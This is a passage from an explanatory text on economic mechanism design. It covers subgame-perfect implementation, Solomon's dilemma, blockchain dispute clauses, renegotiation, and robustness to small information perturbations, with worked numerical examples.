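u_1(x, θ_1) − t_x > u_1(y, θ_1) − t_y and u_1(x, φ_1) − t_x < u_1(y, φ_1) − t_y.

Agent 1 therefore prefers x if the announcement was true and y if the challenge was true. If agent 1 picks y, agent 2 receives t_y + Δ, which includes agent 1's fine. If agent 1 picks x, agent 2 receives t_x − Δ, and the designer keeps both fines. In the second phase, the agents swap roles to reveal θ_2. If nobody challenges in either phase, the designer carries out the goal for the announced θ_1 and θ_2.

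If agent 1 lies, agent 2 can challenge the lie by reporting the truth. Agent 1 then chooses y, and agent 2 receives the fine. If agent 1 is honest, agent 1 responds to any challenge by choosing x, and agent 2 pays the fine. The mechanism works as long as payoffs are bounded, because a large enough fine then outweighs any gain from lying or making a false challenge.

In the price example, the buyer is agent 1, x is the coin flip and y is the whole good for 6. One phase is enough because the seller's preferences are the same in both states. The mechanism also doesn't need a challenge to "high", because the buyer never gains by overstating the quality.

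With three or more agents, the designer can give the fines from a false challenge to an agent who is not involved, so no money leaves the group. The mechanism also works if each agent's preferences are known to just one other agent. Moore and Repullo call this a strong and surprising result, since it lets the designer use people who each know about only one neighbour.

### Why taking turns helps

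In a simultaneous mechanism, a whistle-blower's preferences must change at the outcome the false report would produce. In the price example, that outcome is trade at 10 with certainty, and the buyer's preferences don't change there in a way the designer can use.

In the three-stage mechanism, a challenge leads to a choice between two options, neither of which is trade at 10. The buyer can accept a coin flip for the good or pay extra to get it for certain, and how much the buyer will pay for certainty depends on quality. A preference reversal between any two possible outcomes is enough, provided that someone has a reason to bring about the choice between them when the report is false and not when it is true. Here that person is the seller, whose own preferences do not depend on the state. The seller's reason to challenge depends on the state only because the seller can predict what the buyer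 will choose.

Moore and Repullo call the general requirement Condition C. If the goal picks a in state θ but not in state φ, there must be a chain of outcomes that starts at a and ends with a test pair x, y. In state θ, at each step before the test pair, some agent must like the earlier outcome at least as much as the next one. At the last step, some agent must like x at least as much as y in state θ but prefer y in state φ.

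If we write outcomes as (probability of trade, buyer's money, seller's money), the chain in the price example is

(1, −10, 10), (1/2, −9, −9), (1, −15, 15).

When quality is low, the seller prefers the first outcome to the second, and the buyer prefers the second to the third. When quality is high, the buyer prefers the third to the second. Maskin monotonicity is the special case in which the chain goes directly from a to y.

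### What Moore and Repullo prove

Their first theorem is that Condition C is necessary for subgame-perfect implementation. If a subgame-perfect equilibrium leads to a in state θ, and a is wrong in state φ, then it cannot remain an equilibrium in φ. Either someone now gains by deviating while later play stays the same, which gives a preference reversal, or the play that follows some deviation is no longer an equilibrium. In the second case, the same argument applies from that later point. Because the game has finitely many stages, repeating the argument must eventually lead to a reversal.

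Moore and Repullo also prove that, with three or more agents, a mechanism exists if Condition C holds and the designer can offer a set of outcomes in which each agent has a different favourite and none of these favourites appears in the chains. With two agents, the designer also needs a bad outcome that both like less than anything in the chains, for the same reason as in Nash implementation.

Money usually makes these conditions easy to meet. If everyone wants more of some divisible good and the designer can redistribute it freely, each agent's favourite outcome is to have all of it. Moore and Repullo call such settings economic environments. They show that, under a few mild assumptions, three stages are enough for almost any goal. With two agents, the designer must also be able to threaten to waste enough of the good.

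One of their applications is a contract between two partners who want to share the risk of a project whose returns no outsider can observe. Both partners always want more money, so their rankings of fixed payments never change. But if people become more willing to take risks as they get richer, a partner's choice between two gambles reveals how much that partner earned. The designer can use that choice as the test, even though the contract never involves a gamble.

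The method works only if preferences over feasible outcomes change between states. In the two-trader economy from the previous section, the states differ only in how one trader ranks bundles that the economy cannot supply, so there is no test pair. Moore and Repullo list the Walrasian rule among their applications, but Bochet shows that a designer cannot implement it even in subgame-perfect equilibrium over a class of economies that allows such cases.

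The mechanisms in the general proofs are also much less appealing than the one with fines. Agents move simultaneously at every stage and play integer games whenever they disagree, so Jackson's objection applies again. Moore and Repullo say they present these mechanisms to show what is possible, not what is realistic. *Full Subgame-Perfect Implementation of Optimal Risk Sharing on an Infinite Menu* (2025) identifies another difficulty. If several outcomes satisfy the goal in a state, the agents have to settle on which one to announce, and the general mechanism doesn't help them coordinate. The paper's own mechanism avoids this by having agents post prices in turn and letting the last agent choose.

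### Closing the gap between the conditions

Moore and Repullo's necessary condition is weaker than their sufficient ones. Abreu and Sen (1990), in *Subgame perfect implementation*, nearly closed this gap with what they call Condition α. Vartiainen (2007), in *Subgame perfect implementation*, sets it out as two additions to the chain:

- An agent who is supposed to move play away from an outcome in state φ must not already regard it as the best available, or they would have no reason to move.
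- Suppose everyone except the agent whose preference reverses ranks y first in state φ. Then either the chain has only one step, or different agents are responsible for its last two steps.

Condition α is necessary for subgame-perfect implementation, and with three or more agents it is sufficient if the goal also satisfies no veto power. Monotonicity plays the same role in Nash implementation.

Vartiainen found the exact condition for three or more agents by replacing no veto power with two weaker requirements. One is unanimity, which requires the goal to accept any outcome that everyone ranks first among those the mechanism can produce. The other is α*, a stronger version of α that deals with cases like this one. Two voters always rank a and b joint first. A third ranks the options d, e, c, a, b in state 1 and c, d, e, b, a in state 2. The goal is a in state 1 and c in state 2.

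Only the third voter would deviate from an equilibrium that leads to a. In state 1, this voter must not be able to reach anything better than a, so the only outcomes available are a and b. In state 2, the voter therefore chooses b, and the other two have no reason to deviate. This makes b an equilibrium outcome in state 2, where the goal is c. The problem cannot arise when all rankings are strict, and α and unanimity together are then necessary and sufficient for implementation.

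Vartiainen also gives an example in which extra stages make a voting rule implementable without money. Voters 1 and 2 always rank five candidates a, b, c, d, e. Voter 3 ranks them e, c, b, a, d in state 1 and b, c, e, a, d in state 2. The Borda count, with 4 points for first place down to 0 for last, picks a with 9 points in state 1 and b with 10 in state 2. This rule is not monotonic, because voter 3 ranks a above only d in both states. But the chain a, d, e, b works, because in state 1 voter 3 prefers a to d, voter 1 prefers d to e, and voter 3 prefers e to b, while in state 2 voter 3 prefers b to e.

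If voters may have any ranking, neither the Borda count nor any other rule that adds up points for positions can be implemented in subgame-perfect equilibrium, although plurality with a runoff can. For two agents, Echenique and Núñez report that there is still no known necessary and sufficient condition for subgame-perfect implementation.

### Solomon's dilemma

In the Bible, two women each claim to be the mother of the same baby, and King Solomon proposes to cut it in half. One begs him to give the baby to her rival, while the other tells him to go ahead. Solomon gives the baby to the woman who begged. His plan works because the other woman does not see its purpose; if she did, she could beg too.

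The problem is a standard example of a goal that is not monotonic. The possible outcomes are that one woman, Anna, gets the baby, that the other, Bess, gets it, or that it dies. If Bess is the true mother instead of Anna, Anna still most wants the baby herself, but Bess prefers Anna having it to its death, which she would not if Anna were the mother. "Anna gets the baby" therefore does not rank lower for either woman when Bess is the mother, so a monotonic goal that picks it when Anna is the mother would have to pick it in this case too.

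One solution uses money. Glazer and Rubinstein (2024), in *Magical Implementation*, recount that Glazer and Ma found a game in 1989 whose only subgame-perfect equilibrium outcome gives the baby to the true mother at no charge, and that Perry and Reny generalised it in 1999. In a simple game of this kind, Solomon knows that the mother would pay up to 100 for the baby and the other woman up to 60. He first asks Anna if the baby is hers. If she says no, Bess gets the baby. If she says yes, he asks Bess the same question. If Bess says no, Anna gets the baby. If Bess also says yes, Bess gets the baby for 80 and Anna pays a fine of 1.

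If Anna is the mother, Bess will not pay 80 for a baby worth 60 to her, so Anna can claim the baby and keep it. If Bess is the mother, she would pay 80, so Anna would gain nothing by claiming the baby and would lose 1. Anna therefore says no, and Bess pays nothing.

Gans and Holden (2022), in *A Solomonic Solution to Ownership Disputes*, object that the true mother may not be the one willing to pay more, since the other woman might be distraught and want the baby more. Their alternative uses only how the women rank the outcomes, and it replaces killing the baby with giving it to a third party. They assume that the true mother would rather the baby go to a third party than to a liar, and that the false claimant doesn't care who gets the baby if she doesn't.

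Solomon picks one woman at random as the proposer, and both women say who the mother is. If they agree, the woman they name gets the baby. If they disagree, both pay a small fine and the proposer answers again. If she now agrees with the other woman, Solomon follows their answer and refunds the other woman's fine. If she still disagrees, the baby goes to the third party.

Suppose Anna is the mother and the proposer. If Bess lies, Anna will stick to the truth, because she would rather the third party have the baby than Bess. Bess then pays a fine and doesn't get the baby, so she would rather agree with Anna at once. If Bess is the proposer, Anna still tells the truth, because she would rather pay a small fine and have the baby go to the third party than let Bess have it. Bess again gains nothing by disagreeing. The fine can be as small as Solomon likes.

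Much of the result depends on the new assumptions about preferences. If both women falsely name Anna, Bess prefers the third party to Anna, but if the report were true, she would be indifferent. Bess is therefore a whistle-blower in Maskin's sense, and the goal is now monotonic. Gans and Holden also acknowledge that malice could defeat the mechanism. A small fine would not deter a false claimant who would pay to see the mother lose her child.

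Glazer and Rubinstein assume that the designer knows how people lie, instead of making assumptions about their preferences. In their example, two exam invigilators see one student whisper to another. One invigilator, who dislikes the listener, says the message was "α = 3". The other, who likes the listener, says it was an instruction to solve α + 1 = 4 first. Neither has seen the exam, which does contain that equation. The first could have heard the equation and worked out the answer, but the second could hardly have heard the answer and guessed the equation, so the second is more believable. This method does not rely on equilibrium, and someone who understood it could try to outwit it.

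### Disputes on a blockchain

Gans and Holden apply the same idea to blockchains, which are public ledgers kept by a network of computers. A program on a blockchain can pay whoever submits proof that they did a task. The proof is visible before the network records it, so a bot can front-run the submission by copying the proof, inserting its owner's address, and paying a higher fee to be recorded first.

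Their remedy is a clause that collects claims for a short period (60 seconds in their test version). If there is only one claim, that claimant gets the money. If there are two, the program selects one claimant, who may withdraw. If they withdraw, the other gets paid. If they don't, the program destroys the money or sends it to a third party. A genuine claimant who would rather see the money destroyed than stolen never withdraws, so a copier gains nothing and loses the fee for submitting a claim.

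This depends on the genuine claim arriving in time, because a copier who is the only claimant gets everything. The person who owes the money might also submit a false claim to avoid paying, unless the program puts the money out of their reach. Gans and Holden also suggest using the mechanism for disputes over domain names and impersonation on Twitter.

*Mechanism Design Approaches to Blockchain Consensus* (Gans and Holden, 2022) uses a similar game to decide which transactions the network should record. Two randomly chosen computers each report the next block of transactions. If their reports differ, both pay a fine and the first computer reports again. Since every honest computer has seen the same transactions, the only subgame-perfect equilibrium outcome is the true block, even if the fine is tiny.

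That result assumes that the two computers do not belong to the same attacker. Suppose an attacker controls a share s of the network and gains V from a false block, on top of the normal reward R, and that the fine is F. If the attacker knows when one of its computers is making the proposal, an attack pays when

s > (R + F)/(R + V + F).

With R = 1, F = 1 and V = 8, a share above 20% is enough. Increasing the fine to 9 raises the threshold to about 56%. A negligible fine therefore deters a lone liar but not a group. If computers must report before they know their roles, the threshold becomes the square root of this fraction, or about 45% when F = 1.

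### Large fines and limited wealth

A common objection to the Moore-Repullo mechanism is that people may not be able to pay the fines. *Informational Puts* (2024) describes the general result as relying on large transfers off the equilibrium path. Nobody pays these transfers in equilibrium, but agents have to believe that they would be paid if play left that path.

Suppose a court in the price example will not enforce a fine above 5. A buyer who lies about a high-quality good and then buys it for 6 gets 14 − 6 − 5 = 3, which is more than the 2 from refusing or the 0 from honesty. The seller still challenges, because 6 + 5 = 11 is more than 10. In the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, the buyer lies, the seller challenges, and the buyer pays 11 in total instead of 14. With the original fine of 9, a liar who buys pays 15 for a good worth 14, so the buyer needs a little more money than an honest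 purchase requires.

Moore and Repullo accept this limit. They point out that payoffs need not be linear in money, but it must be possible to punish one agent enough to reward another. The extra wealth needed is small in this example, but it could matter much more in a contract where a party's gain from lying is large compared with what they own.

Some goals can be achieved without fines. In Echenique and Núñez's mechanism, the first person proposes a set of policies. The second either picks one of them or proposes another set at least as large, from which the first must pick. Suppose the policies are the numbers from 0 to 1, and the first person wants a low number while the second wants a high one. If the first proposes all numbers up to m, the second can take m, or can propose all numbers from 1 − m up, from which the first will take 1 − m. The second gets the larger of m and 1 − m, so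 the first does best by choosing m = 0.5, the compromise.

### Renegotiation after a challenge

The mechanism also depends on outcomes that the parties would want to undo. If the buyer refuses the offer and the seller wins the coin flip, the good ends up with the seller, who has no use for it. The two could then make a new deal. Maskin and Moore (1999), in *Implementation and Renegotiation*, study what a designer can achieve when the parties are free to renegotiate.

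Suppose the parties split the gains from any new deal equally. If quality is high and the seller wins the coin flip, the buyer can still get the good for 7. Refusing the offer then gives the buyer 7 + 3.5 − 9 = 1.5, while accepting still gives −1. The buyer now refuses in both states, so the seller never challenges and the buyer always says "low".

The designer can repair the test by lowering the price to 3 and raising the fine to 12. A challenged buyer then buys if quality is high (−1, against −1.5 from refusing) and refuses if it is low (−4.5, against −5 from buying). But a refusal sends 24 in fines to a third party. The buyer and seller would both gain by cancelling the contract before they paid, and without the fines nothing deters a lie. This fits Maskin and Moore's view that losing punishments is usually a more serious problem than losing preference reversals.

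They show that no contract can get around it when both parties are risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about average payoffs. In the price example, let P_H and P_L be the total prices that some contract leads to when quality is high and low. Now suppose the buyer behaves as if quality were low and the seller as if it were high. The contract must prescribe something in this case, say trade with probability λ and an average payment of K. Whenever it prescribes no trade, the parties renegotiate and the buyer pays a further 7 if quality is high or 5 if it is low. This gives two conditions:

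- If quality is high, the buyer must not gain by behaving as if it were low: P_H ≤ K + 7(1 − λ).
- If quality is low, the seller must not gain by behaving as if it were high: P_L ≥ K + 5(1 − λ).

Subtracting the second from the first gives P_H − P_L ≤ 2(1 − λ), so the two prices can differ by at most 2. A seller would therefore not spend 3 to raise quality, although the improvement is worth 4 to the buyer. The argument uses only Nash equilibrium conditions, which every subgame-perfect equilibrium also satisfies, so adding stages does not help.

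Maskin and Moore also explain how risk aversion can weaken this result. If both parties dislike risk, the designer can punish them both with a lottery over money. The contract has to run the lottery immediately after the parties make their choices, before they can cancel it. They can renegotiate once they know the result, but by then they have already faced the risk.

### The dispute over incomplete contracts

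Renegotiation is central to a long dispute about why firms own assets. Grossman and Hart argued in 1986 that ownership matters because contracts cannot cover facts a court cannot verify. Without a contract, the seller in the example would bargain with the buyer after quality is known and get 7 for high quality or 5 for low. The seller would then recover only 2 of the 3 spent on quality. Economists call this the hold-up problem. Owning an asset can help by giving the seller something valuable to fall back on if bargaining fails.

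If the Moore-Repullo mechanism works, it undermines this explanation. The parties could write the three-stage game into their contract, the seller would get 14 for high quality and 10 for low, and the investment would be profitable no matter who owned the assets. Maskin and Tirole made this argument in 1999, using a three-stage mechanism that leads all parties to tell the truth. Hart and Moore replied that year.

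The main question is whether the parties can commit themselves not to renegotiate. Maskin holds that fully rational parties ought to be able to, since the commitment is valuable to them when they sign, but Moore holds that this cannot be assumed. They disagreed about this while writing their joint paper on renegotiation, which assumes that commitment is impossible and refers readers to each side in a footnote.

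In the calculation above, the seller can recover the full 4 with commitment but at most 2 without it. Neither assumption fits every contract. Two firms that can rewrite their agreement in private are close to Hart and Moore's case. Gans and Holden suggest that programs on a blockchain could bring contracts closer to Maskin and Tirole's, because the parties could no longer renegotiate the terms. Even then, both parties must be sure of the facts. Aghion and colleagues show that very small doubts about quality can undo the mechanism.

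## What happens when agents are slightly unsure of the facts

In the three-stage mechanism, the seller challenges a false report of "low" because the seller knows that quality is high and that the buyer knows it too, and can therefore predict that the buyer will buy at 6. Real buyers and sellers judge quality by inspecting the good, and they are occasionally wrong. Aghion and colleagues model this by giving each party a private signal, "high" or "low", that is almost always correct. They call this small departure from complete information an information perturbation.

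A perturbation changes only what the parties know. A high-quality good is still worth 14 and a low-quality one 10, and neither party cares about the messages for their own sake. The change is also small in a strong sense, because when both signals are correct, both parties are nearly sure of the quality, nearly sure that the other is nearly sure, and so on. Even so, the perturbation can eliminate the honest equilibrium and create a bad one.

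### How the honest equilibrium disappears

Suppose the buyer's signal is much more accurate than the seller's. If ε is a small number that measures the noise, the signals have these probabilities:

| Signals | If quality is high | If quality is low |
|---|---|---|
| Both high | 1 − ε − ε² | ε²/2 |
| Buyer high, seller low | ε | ε²/2 |
| Buyer low, seller high | ε²/2 | ε |
| Both low | ε²/2 | 1 − ε − ε² |

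With ε = 0.01, the seller's signal is wrong about once in 100 times and the buyer's once in 10,000. Suppose high and low quality are equally likely beforehand, and the buyer always reports truthfully.

A seller with a high signal starts out 99% sure that quality is high. If the buyer then says "low", the seller concludes that the buyer saw a low signal, so one of the two signals must be wrong. This pair of signals has probability 0.01 if quality is low and 0.00005 if it is high, so the chance that quality is low is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.00005), or about 99.5%.

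The seller now expects the buyer to refuse the offer after a challenge. Challenging would give the seller about −4, while accepting the report gives 10, so the seller doesn't challenge. A buyer with a high signal can foresee this, say "low", and pay 10 for a good that is almost certainly worth 14. Truthful reporting is therefore not an equilibrium. Reducing the noise does not help, because the seller's belief that quality is low is 1/(1 + ε/2), which approaches one as ε shrinks. Under complete information, a seller who knows that quality is high recognises "low" as a lie, however honest the seller expected the buyer to be.

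Aghion and colleagues also rule out equilibria in which the parties randomise but stay close to their original strategies. Suppose the buyer nearly always tells the truth, and the seller nearly always challenges "low" after a high signal and almost never after a low one. A buyer with a high signal then expects about 0 from saying "high" and about −1 from saying "low". A buyer with a low signal expects about −4 from "high" and 0 from "low". The buyer does better by telling the truth in both cases, so always does. But then the seller should never challenge, which contradicts the assumption that the seller nearly always challenges "low" after a high signal.

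This argument requires both the buyer's reports and the seller's challenges to stay close to the original equilibrium. If only the reports must stay close, a fairly good equilibrium exists. With ε = 0.01, a buyer with a high signal lies about 2.8% of the time, and a seller with a high signal challenges "low" about 81% of the time. When this seller hears "low", the chance that the buyer is lying is about 74%, which makes the seller indifferent between challenging and not challenging. The buyer gains 4 from an unchallenged lie and loses 1 from a challenged one, so at this rate of challenges the buyer is indifferent between lying and honesty. As ε shrinks, the lies become rarer and the price is almost always right. Aghion and colleagues acknowledge that their argument leaves room for outcomes like this.

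Two similar results hold for the general mechanism, in which each agent announces their own preferences in turn. If the goal is not strategy-proof, an arbitrarily small perturbation can eliminate every equilibrium without randomisation in which both agents announce their own preferences truthfully. For any goal, there are perturbations under which no equilibria approach honesty by both agents at every step. The second result uses a demanding standard of honesty, because an agent who sensibly defers to the other's truthful announcement counts as dishonest.

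### How an empty threat becomes credible

The more serious problem is the return of the bad Nash equilibrium, in which the buyer always says "low" and the seller never challenges because the buyer would refuse the offer. Subgame perfection rules it out under complete information, but Aghion and colleagues bring it back with different signals:

| Signals | If quality is high | If quality is low |
|---|---|---|
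| Both high | 1 − ε² | ε² |
| Buyer high, seller low | ε²/3 | ε/2 |
| Buyer low, seller high | ε²/3 | ε/2 |
| Both low | ε²/3 | 1 − ε − ε² |

If the two signals differ, the low one is probably right. With ε = 0.01 and equal priors, the chance that quality is low is then about 99.3%.

Since the parties now have private signals, the analysis needs a version of subgame perfection that includes beliefs. In a sequential equilibrium, every move must be best given what the agent believes at that point. Beliefs after an unexpected move must also be ones that agents could reach by assuming that others make occasional mistakes, in the limit as the mistakes become extremely rare. The bad equilibrium passes this test at every stage:

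1. After a challenge, the buyer believes that the seller saw a low signal. A buyer with a high signal therefore thinks that quality is low with probability 99.3%. Buying would give about −5 and refusing about −4, so the buyer refuses. A buyer with a low signal is even surer and also refuses.
2. The seller expects a refusal. Challenging would give the seller about −2 after a high signal and −4 after a low one, while letting the report pass gives 10. The seller never challenges.
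3. The buyer does not expect a challenge. A buyer with a high signal is still 99.5% sure that quality is high, and gets about 4 by saying "low" and 0 by saying "high". A buyer with a low signal gets about 0 by saying "low" and −4 by saying "high". Both say "low".

The price is therefore 10 even when both parties have seen high signals, and this remains true however small ε is.

The equilibrium depends on what the buyer believes after a challenge. Suppose a seller with a low signal challenges by mistake once in 10,000 times, and a seller with a high signal only once in 100 million. A buyer with a high signal initially thinks there is a 0.5% chance that the seller's signal is low. After a challenge, that chance rises to 98%, and approaches 100% if the mistakes become rarer in the same pattern. Under complete information the initial chance is zero, so no pattern of mistakes could raise it. The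 threat would also fail if the buyer's signal were the more accurate one, as in the earlier example, because a buyer with a high signal would then trust her own signal and buy.

The definition of sequential equilibrium allows these mistakes, although their pattern may look arbitrary. The equilibrium also passes one test based on forward induction, the idea that a surprising move reveals something about the player's motives.

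### The general theorem

Aghion and colleagues prove that the same thing can happen with any mechanism for a non-monotonic goal. Their theorem assumes that there are finitely many states, stages and messages, and that agents see all earlier moves, although several may move at once. If such a mechanism implements a non-monotonic goal in subgame-perfect equilibrium under complete information, some arbitrarily small perturbations also give it a sequential equilibrium whose outcome, in at least one state, does not approach the goal as the noise disappears. The theorem holds for any number of agents and fines of any size. Under further assumptions, it extends to mechanisms with infinitely many messages, such as whole numbers.

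The proof builds on Maskin's argument for the necessity of monotonicity:

1. Since the goal f is not monotonic, there are states θ′ and θ″ such that f(θ′) falls in no agent's ranking when the state changes from θ′ to θ″, but f(θ″) is a different outcome.
2. Let m be the agents' equilibrium strategies in θ′. By Maskin's argument, m is also a Nash equilibrium in θ″. Subgame perfection excludes it there because m includes a threat that some agent would not carry out in θ″.
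3. Now perturb the signals. When the state is θ′, there is a small chance that one agent, chosen at random, receives the signal for θ″. All other signals are correct.
4. An agent with the signal for θ″ is nearly sure that it is correct. But if another agent departs from m, this agent concludes that the state is really θ′ and that their own signal was the wrong one. In θ′ the threats in m are worth carrying out, so the agent carries them out.
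5. Since the threats are credible again, nobody gains by departing from m, and the outcome in θ″ is f(θ′).

In the price example, θ′ is low quality and θ″ is high quality. The buyer sees a high signal but, after a challenge, decides the signal was wrong and refuses the offer.

*Implementation with Near-Complete Information* (Kunimoto and Tercieux, 2009), which contains an earlier version of this theorem, explains why the theorem does not contradict David Kreps and Robert Wilson's well-known 1982 result that a small change in initial beliefs cannot create sequential equilibria far from the existing ones. Kreps and Wilson assumed that every combination of state and signals already had some chance of occurring. Under complete information, mismatched signals have no chance of occurring, so even a tiny perturbation introduces possibilities that the agents had ruled out.

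The theorem shows that a bad equilibrium exists under a carefully chosen perturbation. It does not imply that the good equilibrium disappears or that agents would play the bad one. Still, the existence of a bad equilibrium is a serious problem for full implementation.

Aghion and colleagues show that monotonic goals do better. When agents can make and receive payments, a designer can implement any monotonic social choice function with a simultaneous mechanism that withstands small perturbations. A good equilibrium survives, and every equilibrium outcome stays close to the goal. So a designer who insists on robustness to every small perturbation gains little from adding stages.

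### Ownership when the seller does not know the quality

These results weaken Maskin and Tirole's position in the dispute over incomplete contracts, because that position relies on a three-stage mechanism. Aghion and colleagues also give a positive argument for ownership, using a model where only the buyer learns the good's quality. The seller can invest to make high quality more likely. If there is no trade, whoever has the good can use it elsewhere for a fixed value.

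Suppose the good is worth 14 or 10 to the buyer, as before, and 10 elsewhere whatever its quality. The seller can spend 1 to raise the chance of high quality from zero to one half, which increases the good's expected value by 2. If the seller owns the good, they can offer it to the buyer for 13.99. The buyer accepts if quality is high, and the seller uses the good elsewhere if the buyer refuses. Investing raises the seller's expected income by almost 2, so it is worthwhile.

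Without this outside option, the good is wasted unless the buyer gets it, so an efficient contract must give the buyer the good at either quality. But a buyer who gets the good anyway will report whichever quality has the lower price, so the price cannot depend on quality and the seller has no reason to invest. Aghion and colleagues show that even contracts that sometimes withhold the good, or make the parties give up money, cannot come close to full efficiency. This argument does not depend on small perturbations, because the seller knows nothing about quality beyond their own investment.

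### The same problem with dominated strategies

Chung and Ely (2003), in *Implementation with Near-Complete Information*, had already found a similar problem in mechanisms where agents move simultaneously. They studied undominated Nash equilibrium, which excludes equilibria where anyone plays a dominated strategy. Under complete information, mechanisms using this stricter concept can implement almost any social choice function.

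In their example, agent 1 always ranks three outcomes c, a, b. Agent 2 ranks them a, b, c in state 1 and a, c, b in state 2. The goal is a in state 1 and c in state 2, which is not monotonic. Agent 1 picks a row and agent 2 a column:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | a | a |
| **Bottom** | b | c |

In state 1, the only Nash equilibrium is Top and Left, which gives a. In state 2, Top and Left is still an equilibrium, but so is Bottom and Right, which gives c. Agent 2's choice matters only if agent 1 picks Bottom, and in state 2 agent 2 prefers c to b, so Left is dominated. Ruling out Left leaves only the desired equilibrium, Bottom and Right.

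Now suppose that in state 2, agent 2 thinks there is a tiny chance that the state is really 1. Left is then no longer dominated, because it would be the better choice if agent 1 picked Bottom only in state 1. Top and Left is now an undominated equilibrium, and it gives the outcome a in state 2.

Chung and Ely prove that if preferences are strict, only monotonic social choice functions can withstand all such perturbations. The result also holds in some cases where agents are indifferent between outcomes, as long as their indifferences are the same in every state. Aghion and colleagues use a similar perturbation in their proof, but neither theorem implies the other, because a sequential equilibrium can include dominated strategies and an undominated Nash equilibrium can include threats that nobody would carry out.

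### Agents who know their own preferences

In both examples of a bad equilibrium, an agent is unsure of their own preferences. The buyer is unsure what the good is worth to them, and agent 2 is unsure whether they prefer b or c. Chung and Ely point out that if agents always know their own preferences and are unsure only about other people's, every strategy that was dominated under complete information remains dominated.

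In *Robustness of subgame perfect implementation*, Eccles and Wegner (2016) apply the same restriction to mechanisms in which two agents take turns. In their example, a firm offers a worker a high or a low wage, and the worker accepts or leaves. Some workers have an outside offer better than the low wage, and the firm would rather pay them the high wage than lose them. The goal is to pay the high wage only to these workers. This goal is not monotonic, because every worker likes the high wage best.

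If workers know their outside offers and the firm has a nearly perfect signal of them, there is only one sequential equilibrium. A worker's answer to the low wage doesn't depend on what the firm seems to believe, so the firm follows its signal. If instead the firm knows the outside offers and workers are slightly unsure, there is also a bad equilibrium, in which the firm offers everyone the high wage because a worker who unexpectedly received a low offer would take it as a sign that they could do better elsewhere, and would refuse.

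Eccles and Wegner prove that any mechanism in which one agent moves and the other then responds is robust if agents know their own preferences, but they find that mechanisms with more stages often are not. The price example helps explain why. Suppose the buyer knows the quality, must take part, and faces a fine of 9.5 instead of 9, while the seller's signal is wrong 1% of the time. The buyer can no longer credibly threaten to refuse a high-quality good. But there is now an equilibrium in which the buyer always says "high", because the seller would treat an unexpected "low" as a lie and challenge it. A buyer with a low-quality good loses 4 by saying "high" but would lose 4.5 by telling the truth and being challenged.

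A fine of 8.5 removes this equilibrium, because an honest buyer who is challenged then loses only 3.5. In the only remaining equilibrium, a buyer with a high-quality good lies about 3% of the time, and lies become rarer as the seller's signal improves. The designer can therefore get close to the goal here, but only with a carefully chosen fine. Eccles and Wegner likewise show that more goals become robust if the designer accepts rare mistakes.

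This reply narrows the theorem of Aghion and colleagues without refuting it, because it excludes the perturbations that their proof uses. The restriction seems reasonable for workers who know their other job offers, but less reasonable for a buyer whose supplier knows more about the product, a common situation in the contracts that the theorem was meant to address. Chung and Ely give a similar case, in which an employer knows less about the firm's future profits than the employee whose effort produces them.

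### Settling for one good equilibrium

*Robust Implementation with Costly Information* (Pei and Strulovici, 2025) shows that a designer can come close to achieving any goal, monotonic or not, despite small doubts about what agents want. In its main example, a chief executive pays two experts to say whether a contract is sound or flawed. Each expert can find out by reviewing the contract, at a cost. The experts are probably unbiased, but there is a small chance that one of them has a stake in the decision, and the executive does not know what they believe about each other.

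An obvious scheme is to reward the experts if their reports match, and to flip a coin to decide whether to sign if they differ. If both experts are certainly unbiased and the reward is large enough, honesty is an equilibrium. But there may be a 1% chance that expert 1 is biased and always says "flawed" to stop the contract. In some circumstances, expert 2 may then think it slightly more likely than not that expert 1 is biased, and will say "flawed" to match. In others, expert 1 is unbiased but thinks it slightly more likely than not that expert 2 will say "flawed" for this reason, so expert 1 says it too. Pei and Strulovici construct an endless chain of such circumstances, each 1% less likely than the one before. In the only equilibrium, both experts always say "flawed" and neither reads the contract.

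To stop the chain, they propose signing only if both experts say "sound", and paying the experts more for agreeing on "sound" than on "flawed". Suppose 40% of contracts are sound, a review costs 1, and the rewards are 8 for agreeing on "sound" and 2 for agreeing on "flawed". An unbiased expert will say "flawed" regardless of the contract only if they think it at least 55% likely that the other expert will do the same. For the bias to spread, each circumstance in the chain must be at least 18% less likely than the one before, so the total probability of the affected circumstances is at most 5.5 times the original 1%.

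An expert who wants the firm to sign can't cause much trouble either. If the contract is flawed, the other expert will say so and the firm will not sign, so lying only forfeits the reward. This reasoning fails if the expert finds a review too expensive. For such experts, Pei and Strulovici add a third message, a confession of bias, which has the same effect on the decision as "sound" but pays a smaller, safer reward. This version requires one state to be more likely than any other.

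Their mechanisms can go beyond monotonic goals mainly because they need only one good equilibrium. The theorem of Aghion and colleagues concerns full implementation, so it still stands. The cost of information is not the reason, since the mechanisms also work when reviews are free. In the numerical example, both experts saying "sound" without reading the contract is also an equilibrium. It pays each of them 8, while honest reviewing pays an average of 3.4 after costs, so they have a reason to prefer the bad equilibrium.

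Oury and Tercieux showed in 2012 that if the outcome must be nearly right for every set of beliefs close to complete information, the goal must again be monotonic, even when only one equilibrium has to be good. Pei and Strulovici require only that the outcome be right with high probability, as calculated before the experts learn their circumstances, so some experts in the chain can still give the wrong answer as long as they are rare.

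Pei and Strulovici also show that full implementation is difficult in their setting. If the experts do not care about the decision itself, every finite mechanism has an equilibrium in which neither reviews the contract. When one expert's report does not depend on the contract, the other cannot earn more by reading it, because payments depend only on their reports. The same problem arises when the experts do care about the decision but a review costs more than a better decision is worth to them.

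## Approximate implementation through eliminating dominated strategies

A designer who accepts a small chance of some other outcome can achieve almost any goal without integer games or large fines. This is called virtual implementation. A designer can virtually implement a social choice function f if, for any positive error, however small, they can fully implement some function within that error of f in every state. Hitoshi Matsushima introduced the idea in 1988, and Dilip Abreu and Arunava Sen developed it in 1991.

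### Why a small error removes the need for monotonicity

The committee goal that failed monotonicity was to choose the park in state 1 and the library in state 2. Suppose Carla, the only member whose ranking changes, values her first choice at 2, her second at 1 and the park at 0. Her second choice is the library in state 1 and the pool in state 2.

Suppose the official instead aims, in state 1, for a lottery that gives the park with probability 98% and the library and the pool with probability 1% each. As a test outcome, the official can offer Carla a lottery that moves the pool's 1% to the library. In state 1 this lowers her expected payoff from 0.03 to 0.02, so she has no reason to take it, but in state 2 it raises her expected payoff from 0.03 to 0.04. Carla is now a whistle-blower, and a false report of state 1 no longer survives. The official could not make this offer when the goal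 was the park with certainty, because the pool then had no probability to move to the library.

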